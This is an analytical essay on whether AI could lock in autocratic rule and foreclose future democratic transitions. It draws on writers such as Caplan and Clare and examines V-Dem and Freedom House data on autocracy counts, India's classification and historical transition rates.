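# Foreclosed democratization: the loss of future democracies if AI entrenches autocratic rule

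## What does it mean to say that AI could foreclose democratization?

Most people live under governments they cannot vote out. Such governments have sometimes given way to democracy, but artificial intelligence (AI) could make today's autocrats so hard to remove that countries which would have become democracies in the coming decades or centuries never do. This loss of future democracies is called foreclosed democratization. The argument is that it would be the greatest harm from AI in autocratic hands, greater than the immediate arrests and censorship.

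In one hypothetical history, a general seizes power in a country of 50 million people. He and his successors rule for forty years, and then the regime negotiates an end to its rule, holds a free election and loses. In a second history, events are the same until the fortieth year, when the government acquires AI systems that identify organizers early and guard the ministries without conscripts who might refuse to fire. The regime never negotiates an end to its rule or holds a free election.

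A count of political prisoners during those forty years would be the same in both histories, because they differ only afterwards. If the population stays level and the new democracy survives, people in the country that democratizes spend 2 billion person-years under autocracy over a century, while people in the country that does not spend 5 billion. Over two centuries, the figures are 2 billion and 10 billion. During those additional years under autocracy, people suffer further repression and lack the power to choose and dismiss their government, which people in the democratic country have.

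### Autocracy, entrenchment and foreclosure

An autocracy is a state whose rulers are not chosen through free and fair multiparty elections. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without the freedoms or fairness that would give voters a real choice. For example, opposition parties may appear on the ballot while the government runs the television stations and jails the strongest candidate. V-Dem, a research institute that scores how democratic countries are, counts both types as autocracies.

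A democratic transition is a country's change from autocracy to democracy. Many political changes don't qualify. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping loosened the state's control over farming and daily life, but China remained a dictatorship. A coup that replaces one junta with another isn't a democratic transition either.

Entrenchment makes rulers already in power much harder to remove, while foreclosure is the loss of democratic transitions that would otherwise have happened. Entrenchment can happen without foreclosure. If a monarchy would have lasted another three hundred years anyway, better security services make the king safer but prevent no democratic transition in that time. Foreclosure is also much harder to observe, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. No one can identify a particular transition that was foreclosed. At best, one can estimate how many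 transitions should have occurred and check whether there were fewer.

Foreclosed democratization concerns autocrats who are already in power and use AI to stay there. A faction that used AI to overthrow a working democracy would do a different kind of harm, since it would destroy a democracy that already exists.

Much of the relevant writing is about totalitarian states, which are a small and extreme subset of autocracies. Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators* traces the distinction between totalitarian states and other autocracies to Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who lived under Franco. Linz saw that Franco's Spain was clearly not a democracy but was quite unlike Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, and he thought most non-democratic regimes had more in common with Franco's. So a finding about Stalinism may have little bearing on the typical autocracy of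 today.

### The five premises

The argument has five parts:

1. Most people live under autocracy.
2. Many autocracies would in time have become democracies if AI had not intervened.
3. AI could close the routes by which autocracies become democracies.
4. The closure could last.
5. The loss of those democratic futures outweighs the other costs of entrenchment.

The loss is roughly the product of the first four parts, L = N × d × c × T, where N is the number of people under autocracy, d is the share of them whose countries would have democratized without AI, and c is the share of those transitions that AI prevents. T is the number of years of democracy that each prevented transition would have brought before the closure ended, so L is measured in person-years of democracy lost. If N is 6 billion, d is a half, c is a fifth and T is fifty years, L is 30 billion person-years. Only the 6 billion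 figure comes from a source, and the estimate ignores population growth and democracies that later break down. Because the parts are multiplied, the loss is close to zero if d, c or T is close to zero, whatever the other values are.

An error in the head count would matter less than an error in any of the other four. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, Rose Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If the true figure were half that, the loss would be half as large, but the rest of the reasoning would still hold.

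Whether autocracies would have democratized without AI matters much more. If they would not have, AI forecloses no democratization, even where it entrenches autocracy completely. Foreclosure therefore requires that, without AI, autocracies would become democracies often enough to matter. It is not enough that autocrats regularly lose power, because many of them lose it to other autocrats.

If AI cannot close the routes to democracy, autocracies will keep falling at the same pace as before, and AI will not have foreclosed democratization. AI might even speed up their fall. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the common assumption that AI favors autocracies over democracies, arguing that its political effects depend on state capacity, civil society and how a government adopts it.

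If the foreclosure is temporary, it only delays democracy. A regime that stays in power ten years longer does its people real harm, but the harm is bounded, and it is no longer obvious that losing a decade of democracy is worse than the police repression during that decade.

The last premise is a value judgment, and it can be wrong even if the other four are right. Foreclosure would then be real and large but not the main concern. Stephen Clare opens 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* with the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its population. Almost all the harm came from what the regime did rather than how long it lasted. Anyone who holds that lost democratic futures are the main harm of entrenchment has to explain why they outweigh atrocities like Cambodia's.

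### Where the premises come from

No single text appears to set out all five premises. The argument draws on several authors, most of whom were writing about related topics. When 80,000 Hours posted Clare's profile to a discussion forum, it noted in the preface that not a lot had been written even on stable totalitarianism, the better-known topic.

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was "inherent or accidental" in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, extracts of which had appeared in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). He leaned towards accidental. The Nazis faced no serious internal opposition and fell only to military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was most secure while they were starving millions of people. On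 his account, totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

Caplan attributed that unwillingness to the existence of richer and freer countries. Party elites were especially likely to know these countries first-hand, and they lost faith when they saw the difference. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stagnate and eventually fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. He thought regimes could escape it if there were no free countries left to compare with, or if technology solved the succession problem, for example through brain scans that expose closet sceptics inside the party or drugs that keep a leader alive indefinitely.

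AI has almost no part in Caplan's argument. It comes up in a footnote replying to Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. Two other footnotes are more relevant to ordinary autocracies. In them, Caplan noted that authoritarian rule, as distinct from totalitarian rule, has historically been quite durable, and that authoritarian governments face only a weak version of the dilemma because many of them keep their people reasonably prosperous. Such regimes need less help from technology to last, but AI may also prevent fewer democratic transitions, because fewer would have happened without it.

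The idea that a lost future can outweigh a present disaster comes from philosophy. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to a New York Review of Books review of Toby Ord's work, Parfit guessed that most people see the larger moral gap between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was much greater, because the death of the last one percent destroys the entire human future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, extended this thinking to political outcomes. Besides extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization, he listed the unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an EA Forum reference entry, Ord also divides such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want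 them. The entry gives North Korea as an arguable local example of the enforced kind, which only some want.

Ord's concept does not fit foreclosed democratization exactly, because it concerns humanity as a whole ending up with a future of little or no value. A world in which today's autocracies stay autocratic and today's democracies stay free is far from that. The loss also differs from the one in Parfit's example, where the last one percent die and later people never exist. Under foreclosure, later people do exist, but each loses the difference between a life under autocracy and a life under democracy. That difference may be large, but it is smaller than the value of a whole life, so Parfit's conclusion does not by itself establish the premise about value.

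AI is central to the later writing. In 2021, Ben Garfinkel gave an economic reason for pessimism, that automation would take away the leverage ordinary people had used to make elites concede the vote, though he was asking whether democracy as a whole would recede. Clare's profile followed in 2024, and 80,000 Hours announced it to its readers that year in *Why Orwell would hate AI*. Clare sorted the causes of past totalitarian collapse into external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem, and described how AI might counter each. On succession, he differs from Caplan in suggesting that a dictator could hand the state's weapons and surveillance to an AI system with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death.

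One of the four scenarios in Clare's profile, "One country is lost", comes closer to the foreclosure argument than anything else in this literature. Most of the profile concerns a regime that dominates the world or a large part of it, but in this scenario a totalitarian government in a single large country uses AI and surveillance to entrench itself indefinitely. The government does not have to invent the technology, since it can buy, copy or steal it. Much of the value of humanity's future might survive, but a substantial fraction of humanity would live under oppression without end. Clare also wrote that a stable totalitarian regime would "end any hope of the situation improving in the future", which describes foreclosure without using the term. He did not ask how likely improvement had been, or whether losing that chance is worse than the violence.

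Hadshar's profile is mainly about very small groups that acquire extreme power, often by seizing it, rather than sitting autocrats, but two of her points also apply to them. First, people whose labor no longer matters cannot gain leverage by striking, and an uprising could do little against an automated army, so a regime backed by AI would be harder to overturn than past ones even if nearly everyone opposed it. Second, she counts missing out on "really good futures" as a harm separate from tyranny, one that would remain under a benevolent dictator.

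Caplan and Clare provide most of the support for the premise that foreclosure could last, and Clare, Garfinkel and Hadshar do the same for the premise that AI could cause it. Parfit and Ord supply the form of the claim about value. Clare and Hadshar both report how common autocracy is, but none of these writers really defends the premise that many of today's autocracies would otherwise have democratized. That seems to be the largest gap in the current argument, and support for the premise has to come from political scientists' records of past transitions.

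### More repressive, longer-lasting, permanent

People who worry about autocrats using AI often conflate three claims: that autocracies will become more repressive, that they will last longer, and that they will last forever. The claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while another is false.

A regime can become more repressive without lasting longer. In George Orwell's *1984*, the state watches its citizens through a two-way television, the telescreen. Caplan granted that such technology would make dissent easier to root out but still thought it "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". Totalitarian regimes were very stable without it as long as their leaders believed in them, and after Stalin the Soviet state kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime came from doubters inside the party, whom street cameras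 would not find. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for the Soviet Union, but less so for an electoral autocracy whose rulers fear a crowd in the capital after a stolen election, because surveillance could help them stop the protests that might remove them.

Longer rule doesn't have to mean more repression, either. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave laborers, and the party still held power for decades. Caplan acknowledged that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a population so docile that its rulers would hardly need violence. Hadshar argues that autocrats repress partly to keep their position, so a ruler who could never lose it would have no rational need to torture dissidents or censor the press, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. A mild, permanent autocracy would score low on any index of political violence. It would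 also be the purest case of foreclosure, because nearly all of the harm would be the loss of a democratic future.

AI could delay democratization or prevent it permanently. Suppose a hundred autocracies each have a 2 percent chance per year of becoming a democracy (an illustrative figure). About 87 of them would make the transition within a century. If AI cut the chance to 1 percent, about 63 would, which is 24 fewer. After three centuries, the counts would be nearly 100 and about 95, so halving the rate mostly postpones democracy, raising the average wait from fifty years to a hundred. If AI cut the chance to zero and held it there, none would make the transition, and the years of democracy lost would grow without limit.

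Lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it is likely to last for centuries or longer, belongs to that last case. The published probabilities are mostly for lock-in too. Caplan gives 5 percent to a world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand, and Clare gives about 0.3 percent to a regime that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals and entrenches itself. Neither estimate covers the chance that AI keeps an ordinary autocracy in place for an extra generation or two. That outcome is less extreme and surely more probable, and because billions of people live under autocracy, even a delay of that length would deprive them of a great many years of democracy in total.

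## How many people live under autocracy, and how firm is the count?

About 6 billion people, 74 percent of the world's population, lived under autocracy at the end of 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's yearly survey of political regimes (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral, with 3.8 billion people, and 35 are closed, with 2.3 billion. More people now live in closed autocracies than in all the world's democracies, which have 2.2 billion.

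In 2005 the world's population was split evenly between autocracies and democracies. The share of people under autocracy has since risen steeply because some very large countries, above all India, became autocracies. The number of autocracies has grown much less, from a low of 82 in 2004 to 92 in 2025. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, last updated April 2026) gives the number of people in democracies as 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall.

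The claim that most people live under autocracy has become much stronger in the last decade, but it depends heavily on how V-Dem classifies one country.

### From expert ratings to a regime type

V-Dem builds its regime types from thousands of expert judgments. For each country and year, typically five to ten experts answer narrow questions, such as how far the government censors the media or whether it intimidated the opposition during an election. Most are scholars who live in the country or hold its citizenship. They choose from a short scale with a written definition for each step. On whether an election was free and fair, for example, the lowest answer means that the official results had little to do with what voters wanted, while the highest allows for some human error if it was largely unintentional and had no significant consequences.

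The experts often disagree, by nearly a full step on average. As Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a statistical model combines their answers into one estimate. It adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, and it gives less weight to an expert whose ratings move opposite to everyone else's. It also produces a margin of error, which widens when the experts disagree.

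V-Dem then combines the estimates into three sub-indices, for clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. Two more sub-indices are largely factual and cover the share of citizens who have the vote, and whether and how officials are elected. Each of the five runs from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index is halfway between their weighted average and their product. Including the product stops a country from making up for a censored press with universal suffrage. Suppose a country scores 1 on suffrage and on elected officials but 0.5 on each of the other three. With equal weights (a simplification), the average is 0.7 and the product is 0.125, so the country scores about 0.41.

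A further step sorts countries into types. A country with multiparty elections for the executive counts as an electoral autocracy if its scores are below a threshold and as an electoral democracy if they are above it. An electoral democracy becomes a liberal democracy if courts and parliament also constrain the government and the law protects civil liberties. A small change in a country's scores can therefore move its whole population between the totals for autocracy and democracy. The types can also lag behind events because, according to the V-Dem Institute, experts rate the election questions only in years with a national election.

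### The grey zone and India

Some countries score so close to the threshold between democracy and autocracy that the margin of error covers both sides. Nord and colleagues call this the grey zone. It contains 13 countries classed as electoral democracies that could be autocracies, including Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia, and 8 classed as electoral autocracies that could be democracies, including Indonesia and Mexico. The number of autocracies could therefore be from 84 to 105.

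The report's country table lists India as an electoral autocracy and does not mark it as a borderline case. One sentence in the report describes India as an electoral democracy since 2017, but this is evidently a slip, because the regional population figures also treat it as an autocracy. However, V-Dem's margin of error mainly reflects disagreement among its experts, so if they all lean the same way, the margin can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

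The case for V-Dem's classification is that conditions in India have deteriorated over many years and in many areas. According to Our World in Data, the reclassification followed declines in the independence of the election authorities and the fairness of elections, and especially in freedom of expression, the media and civil society. India's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the executive to the electoral score, has fallen by 0.309 since 2008 on a scale of 0 to 1. The case against the classification is that India still holds national elections in which the opposition wins many seats, and not every measure classifies the country as an autocracy.

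The table shows how the world total changes if V-Dem is wrong about India, the grey zone or both. It uses a population of almost 1.5 billion for India and 8.3 billion for the world, which is the sum of V-Dem's figures for the four regime types. The grey-zone rows use rough population figures.

| Classification | People under autocracy | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's best estimate | 6.1 billion | 74% |
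| All 13 grey-zone democracies are autocracies | 6.5 billion | about 78% |
| All 8 grey-zone autocracies are democracies | 5.6 billion | about 68% |
| India alone is a democracy | 4.6 billion | about 56% |
| India and the 8 grey-zone autocracies are democracies | 4.2 billion | about 51% |
| Closed autocracies only | 2.3 billion | 28% |

Reclassifying India as a democracy would lower the share of the world's people living under autocracy by about 18 percentage points, more than three times as much as reclassifying all eight grey-zone autocracies. A comfortable majority would still live under autocracy, but reclassifying the grey-zone countries too would leave only a bare majority. V-Dem seems unlikely to have misjudged all nine countries in the same direction. Even if it has, more than 4 billion people still live under autocracy, which is plenty for an argument about lost democratic futures.

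How concentrated these people are in two countries matters more than the exact total. China has roughly 1.4 billion people, about three-fifths of everyone living in a closed autocracy, and India has about two-fifths of everyone living in an electoral autocracy. Together they have 2.9 billion of the 6.1 billion people living under autocracy, or nearly half, and the rest are spread across 90 other countries.

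In the formula for the loss, d is a share of people, not countries, so it depends heavily on India and China. If half of the 92 autocracies would have democratized, but not India or China, d would be far below a half, whereas it could be close to a half if those two would have democratized and hardly any others. An average over many small autocracies is a weak guide to what would have happened in India or China, and no statistical record is much help in judging two such unusual countries.

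### What other measures show

Freedom House is an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties. Its staff report in HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026) that only 21 percent of people live in countries it rates Free, down from 46 percent in 2005. The share of countries rated Free has hardly changed, at around 45 percent, according to *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* (Richter, 2026). As with V-Dem, the change is driven by populous countries such as India, which Freedom House moved from Free to Partly Free in 2021.

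The other 79 percent do not all live under autocracy, because Freedom House's middle category, Partly Free, includes some countries that V-Dem considers democracies. V-Dem counts Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi as electoral democracies, for example, but Freedom House rated all three Partly Free until *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) raised them to Free. The two organizations agree more closely on the trend. In 2025, Freedom House recorded declines in 54 countries and improvements in 35, the twentieth consecutive year in which global freedom fell. But 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have kept that rating throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of democracy.

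The Economist Intelligence Unit has long classed India as a "flawed democracy", so a count based on its categories would place India's population under democracy rather than autocracy. Even so, Our World in Data reports that the Unit's ratings show democracy declining in India and the number of democracies falling worldwide.

The Lexical Index relies less on judgment. It checks countries against an ordered list of mostly observable conditions, such as whether they hold multiparty elections and whether those elections are competitive. On this index India is still a democracy, and the number of people living in democracies has fallen by less. The measures broadly agree that democracy in India has weakened, but they differ on whether India is still a democracy, which determines whether its 1.5 billion people are counted as living under autocracy.

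### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng question whether the global decline in democracy is real. They point out that V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but assumes that experts' standards stay the same over time. If years of news about democratic decline make all the experts stricter, scores will fall even in countries where nothing has changed.

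Little and Meng therefore looked for indicators that need little judgment, most importantly whether ruling parties lose elections. A government that censors the press and packs the election commission does so largely to stay in power, so if such methods were spreading and working, fewer ruling parties should lose. They found instead that the rate at which ruling parties lose has been roughly flat since the late 1990s. In the last 15 years of their data, which run to 2020, it was also flat within democracies and within autocracies. Between 2000 and 2018, incumbents reached their term limits 234 times, tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the period. The number of journalists in jail did rise, though the number murdered for their work fell after about 2008.

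Little and Meng argue that the evidence for a large worldwide decline in democracy is weak. They do not claim to have shown that democracy is stable, and they accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic. They also warn that trends weighted by population are "highly sensitive to the coding of the largest countries", a warning that applies to the 74 percent figure.

V-Dem's researchers have two kinds of reply. First, Knutsen and colleagues argue that Little and Meng's indicators miss the damage because autocrats have learned to avoid the abuses that are easiest to document. They leave several parties on the ballot and put pressure on the media and the courts instead. One measure that Little and Meng use grades legislative elections on a seven-point scale, and in the bottom five grades the opposition has no seats at all. A government can do a great deal of harm before its country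 drops that far. This is a good objection to several of the indicators, and it would apply to India. It is less convincing against the record of incumbents losing elections, since manipulation that entrenches incumbents should sometimes help them win.

They also reply that if the experts had simply become gloomier, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, however, 32 countries had clear declines on the Electoral Democracy Index, 11 had clear improvements and more than 100 had neither. Experts can also revise their old ratings, but from 2019 on fewer than 1.4 percent did so for any given question, and those who did were not consistently harsher.

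Neither test is conclusive. Pessimism might affect ratings only in ambiguous cases, and declines were more common among countries with middling scores, where experts have the most room for interpretation. Experts could also judge new events more strictly without revising their old ratings. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model would probably not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter in the same years. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well, so that they see recent events against a longer history.

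In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on the experts who rate countries. They surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024, and found that 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of the group gave their view of the global trend before answering about their own country, and the rest answered in the reverse order. If global pessimism colors local judgments, the experts who considered the world first should be gloomier about their own country.

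On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts who considered the world first gave their own country 0.31 on average, while the other experts gave theirs 0.35, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group also rated restaurants in their country lower, at 0.63 against 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant. The researchers take these results as a sign that experts can separate global trends from the subject they know best.

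That reading is a little generous, because the plausible range for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a mild treatment for people who have been reading about democratic decline for years. Comparing the experts' opinions with the ratings they had already submitted to V-Dem provides more useful evidence. Those ratings followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. In a simulation, replacing the actual, pessimistic pool of experts with an equally optimistic one moved the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. An effect of that size could matter for a global average that has moved only slightly, or for a country in the grey zone, but it is far too small to explain the drop in India's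 score.

Experts could also be wrong for reasons other than global pessimism. For example, the survey did not test whether experts on India share a dislike of its present government, and such a bias could be larger.

Most of the count holds even if Little and Meng are right. Their criticism is mainly about change over time, so it casts more doubt on the rise from 50 to 74 percent than on whether China, Saudi Arabia or North Korea is an autocracy today. It takes little expert judgment to tell whether a country lets more than one party compete for control of the executive. The figure of 2.3 billion people in closed autocracies is therefore the firmest part of the total, while stricter standards could have inflated the figure of 3.8 billion in electoral autocracies.

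### An election the ruler can lose

The difference between the two types also affects what AI would have to do to foreclose democracy. An electoral autocracy already holds elections that could remove its ruler. In India's 2024 election, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority and had to govern with coalition partners. India could return to democracy without a new constitution or a revolution if the opposition won the next election and then restored the freedoms of the press and civil society. Something similar happened in 1977, when Indira Gandhi, who had suspended civil liberties in 1975, called an election and lost it.

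In India, foreclosure would mean that the government could no longer lose an election. It might use AI to flood voters with tailored propaganda or to find and harass opposition organizers, while still holding elections on schedule. It would be hard to pinpoint the year the chance of a democratic transition disappeared, because a government can also win several fair elections in a row.

China has no election of this kind to corrupt. A transition there would require the Communist Party to allow real competition for power, or to lose power to people who would. AI would foreclose a transition by preventing either from happening, and China's political institutions could meanwhile look exactly as they do now.

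Most electoral autocracies probably lie between these two. Russia, Egypt and Rwanda are in the same category as India, yet few observers expect their presidents to lose an election. Not all of the 3.8 billion people in electoral autocracies live in countries that a single election could make democratic.

India's classification also determines how this report would describe the harm if a ruling party used AI to make itself irremovable. It would be foreclosed democratization if India is already an autocracy, and the destruction of an existing democracy if it is not. Indians would lose much the same thing either way, the power to dismiss their government, so the classification changes the number of people counted as living under autocracy more than it changes what is at stake for them. China is clearly an autocracy, and the size of the loss there depends on whether the country would ever have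 democratized without AI.

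## How often do autocracies become democracies, and how often would they without AI?

Since the 1970s, dozens of autocracies have become democracies, among them Spain, South Korea, Poland and Chile. Some, such as Hungary, have since gone back to autocracy, while China and Saudi Arabia have stayed autocratic. Past transitions give a rough yearly rate for the average country. Political scientists disagree about whether that rate would have continued without AI.

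### Three waves and three reversals

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1991 that democracy spreads in waves, periods when far more countries become democracies than cease to be, and that a reversal follows each wave. His first wave lasted from 1828 to 1926, as countries in Europe, the Americas and the British dominions extended the vote. Between 1922 and 1942, fascists, soldiers and foreign invaders destroyed many of these democracies, leaving only 12, according to Brewminate's *Huntington's Three Waves of Democracy since the 19th Century*. The second wave followed the Allied victory in the Second World War and peaked in 1962 with 36 democracies. By the mid-1970s the number had fallen to 30.

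The third wave of democratization began in Lisbon on 25 April 1974, when army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted nearly five decades. It spread through southern Europe and Latin America and, after the Cold War, to much of the former communist world. According to Persuasion's *Green Shoots Amid the Third Wave of Democratic Backsliding*, under 30 percent of countries were democracies before this expansion, and over 60 percent were by the end of the century.

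Many scholars think a third reversal followed, although others doubt that the recent decline amounts to a wave. Those who see a reversal disagree about when it started. Staffan Lindberg, the founder of V-Dem, dates it from the late 1990s, while *There and back again* (Sika and Szent-Iványi, 2026) dates it from the early 2010s. V-Dem's data can support either date, because the number of countries becoming less democratic began to climb around the turn of the century but overtook the number becoming more democratic only in 2012.

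The waves are partly a product of definitions. Most lists place Switzerland in the first wave, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. If democracy requires votes for women, the wave pattern largely disappears, according to Brewminate. The waves also depend on whether one counts democracies or calculates their share of all countries. Suppose 36 of 100 countries are democracies, and 40 colonies then become independent as autocracies. The share falls from 36 to 26 percent, although no country has become less democratic. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, finds three waves of democratization since 1789 when he uses the average democracy score, but four when he uses the balance between countries with rising and falling scores.

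The expansion of democracy after 1974 is so large that it appears under any of these choices. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975 and 95 at the peak in 2016. But an average transition rate depends heavily on how much of a wave of democratization the period includes, and any period that starts around 1970 includes all of the largest one.

### Counting attempts since 1970

V-Dem's researchers divide this history into episodes. A democratization episode begins when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.01 in a year. It counts only if the rises add up to more than 0.1 within several years, because smaller changes could be measurement error. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues used this method in *Episodes of regime transformation* and identified 680 episodes of democratization or autocratization between 1900 and 2019.

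Lindberg's "Fifty Years of the Third Wave(s)" (2026) uses the same method and counts 149 democratization episodes in 110 non-democratic countries between 1970 and 2024, and 105 autocratization episodes in 75 countries. Nord and colleagues date the autocratization episodes to the past 25 years, but Re: Russia, an analysis site, dates them to the whole period since 1970 in *Autocracy 2025* (2026). If Nord and colleagues are right, about four autocratization episodes have begun each year this century, compared with an average of fewer than three democratization episodes a year since 1970. V-Dem's yearly counts of autocratizing countries, 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025, fit their reading better.

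The number of countries in a democratization episode rose from 13 in 1975 to 73 in 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up. It fell to 27 by 2005 and 18 by 2012, and was 18 again in 2025. These figures overstate how often countries start to democratize, because a country counts in every year of its episode. V-Dem identified only three new episodes in 2025, in Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius, and all three were recovering from a recent decline in democracy.

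Nord and colleagues also report that 70 percent of autocracies that start a democratization episode succeed, but this figure is based on only ten countries. Of the 18 countries democratizing in 2025, eight were already democracies when they began to improve. The other ten were autocracies. Seven of them are now democracies (Bolivia, Fiji, The Gambia, Mauritius, Montenegro, the Seychelles and Timor-Leste), and three are not (Benin, Thailand and Zambia).

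These ten are a poor sample of all attempts because they include only those still under way. A failed attempt drops off the list, as Tunisia's did in 2025, while a successful country can stay on it for decades as its score slowly rises. Timor-Leste has been on it since the late 1990s. Lindberg's 110 countries are a better guide. According to Re: Russia, 60 of them (55 percent) were democracies in 2024.

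The seven countries that succeeded are also very small. Together they have just under 20 million people, equal to about a third of one percent of everyone living under autocracy. Even a high success rate among such small countries would free few people from autocracy.

Many episodes end before a country reaches democracy. A government under pressure may release prisoners, legalize opposition parties and hold elections that it then manipulates. These changes can raise the country's score by 0.1 and still leave it an autocracy. In Myanmar, the generals allowed a decade of liberalization and then took back full control in a coup in 2021. V-Dem counts the country as an autocracy throughout. Such outcomes became common after the Cold War. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) says that many late third-wave transitions, perhaps most, led to competitive authoritarian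 regimes, in which the opposition can contest elections but the government gives itself an unfair advantage.

### From episodes to a yearly rate

Dividing these counts by the number of country-years, one for each year that each autocracy existed, gives an annual rate. There were about 120 autocracies in 1975, 82 in 2004 and 92 in 2025, which gives about 5,500 to 6,000 country-years between 1970 and 2024. With 149 episodes in that time, an autocracy had a roughly 2.5 to 2.7 percent chance of starting to democratize in any given year.

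The transition rate must be lower, since many of those starts failed. Counting one transition for each of the 60 countries that were democracies in 2024 gives a minimum of about 1 percent per year. This leaves out countries that became democracies and then relapsed, and any second transition by the same country. A middle estimate assumes that 55 percent of episodes succeeded, the same as the share of countries that ended up democratic.

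| Assumption | Transitions | Transition rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2024, one for each country democratic in 2024 (minimum) | 60 | 1.0–1.1% |
| 1970–2024, 55% of episodes succeeded | about 82 | 1.4–1.5% |
| 1970–2024, 70% of episodes succeeded | about 104 | 1.7–1.9% |
| 1970–2024, every episode succeeded (maximum) | 149 | 2.5–2.7% |
| 2012–2025, transitions V-Dem mentions by name (minimum) | 11 | 0.9% |

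The last row leaves out the boom in transitions of the early 1990s. Nord and colleagues describe transitions since 2012 in Libya, Armenia, The Gambia, the Seychelles, Montenegro, Bolivia, Honduras, Zambia, Fiji and Mauritius, and a policy brief from the V-Dem Institute adds the Maldives. There were about 88 autocracies in a typical year of this period, so 11 transitions mean that about 0.9 percent of autocracies became democracies each year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because neither publication is meant to list every transition.

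But four of the 11 countries, Bolivia, the Maldives, Mauritius and Zambia, had recently been democracies. Mauritius, one of Africa's oldest democracies, spent only about two years as an autocracy. Without those four, the minimum is about 0.6 percent. That lower figure is more relevant to China or Saudi Arabia, which have no recent democracy to restore.

### Recoveries and relapses

V-Dem's researchers call it a U-turn when a country becomes less democratic and then, within about five years, starts to recover. They find that 52 percent of autocratization episodes since 1900 became U-turns, as did 73 percent of episodes in the last 30 years. In nine out of ten U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. If most slides towards autocracy reverse, the outlook for democracy is much better than the fall in V-Dem's global scores suggests.

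However, those percentages cover much more than autocracies becoming democracies. They include Brazil and Poland, where voters replaced the government before democracy broke down, and Thailand, which became more and then less repressive but was an autocracy throughout. The most useful figure for foreclosure covers only countries where democracy had broken down. The V-Dem Institute reports that democracy returned through a U-turn in 54 percent of these countries over the last 30 years.

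Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argued in 2025 that most such recoveries don't last. They examined countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, and found that nearly 90 percent fell below their regained level of democracy within five years. They partly attribute this to the lasting damage that a short period of autocracy can do, for example through repressive laws that remain in force after the government that passed them has gone.

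Both findings can be true, because V-Dem's researchers measure how far a country has recovered by the end of the U-turn, while their critics look at the following five years. Zambia fits both findings. It became a democracy again in 2022, the year after an opposition victory. But the new government then attacked the press and other freedoms, and by 2025 V-Dem rated Zambia an autocracy again.

The 90 percent figure counts a country as a failure even if its score slips only a little below its restored level and it remains a democracy, so it does not mean that nine in ten countries became autocracies again. The Maldives has become less democratic since 2023 but is still a democracy and well above where it started.

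A rough breakdown rate, the chance per year that a democracy becomes an autocracy, gives a better sense of how long a new democracy might last. Between 2016 and 2025, at least eight autocracies became democracies, but the total number of democracies still fell by eight. At least 16 democracies must therefore have broken down, or about 2 percent of them per year. Kaufman (2025) considers the extent of outright democratic collapse far from catastrophic, citing Daniel Treisman's observation in 2023 that the proportion of democracies was still close to its all-time high.

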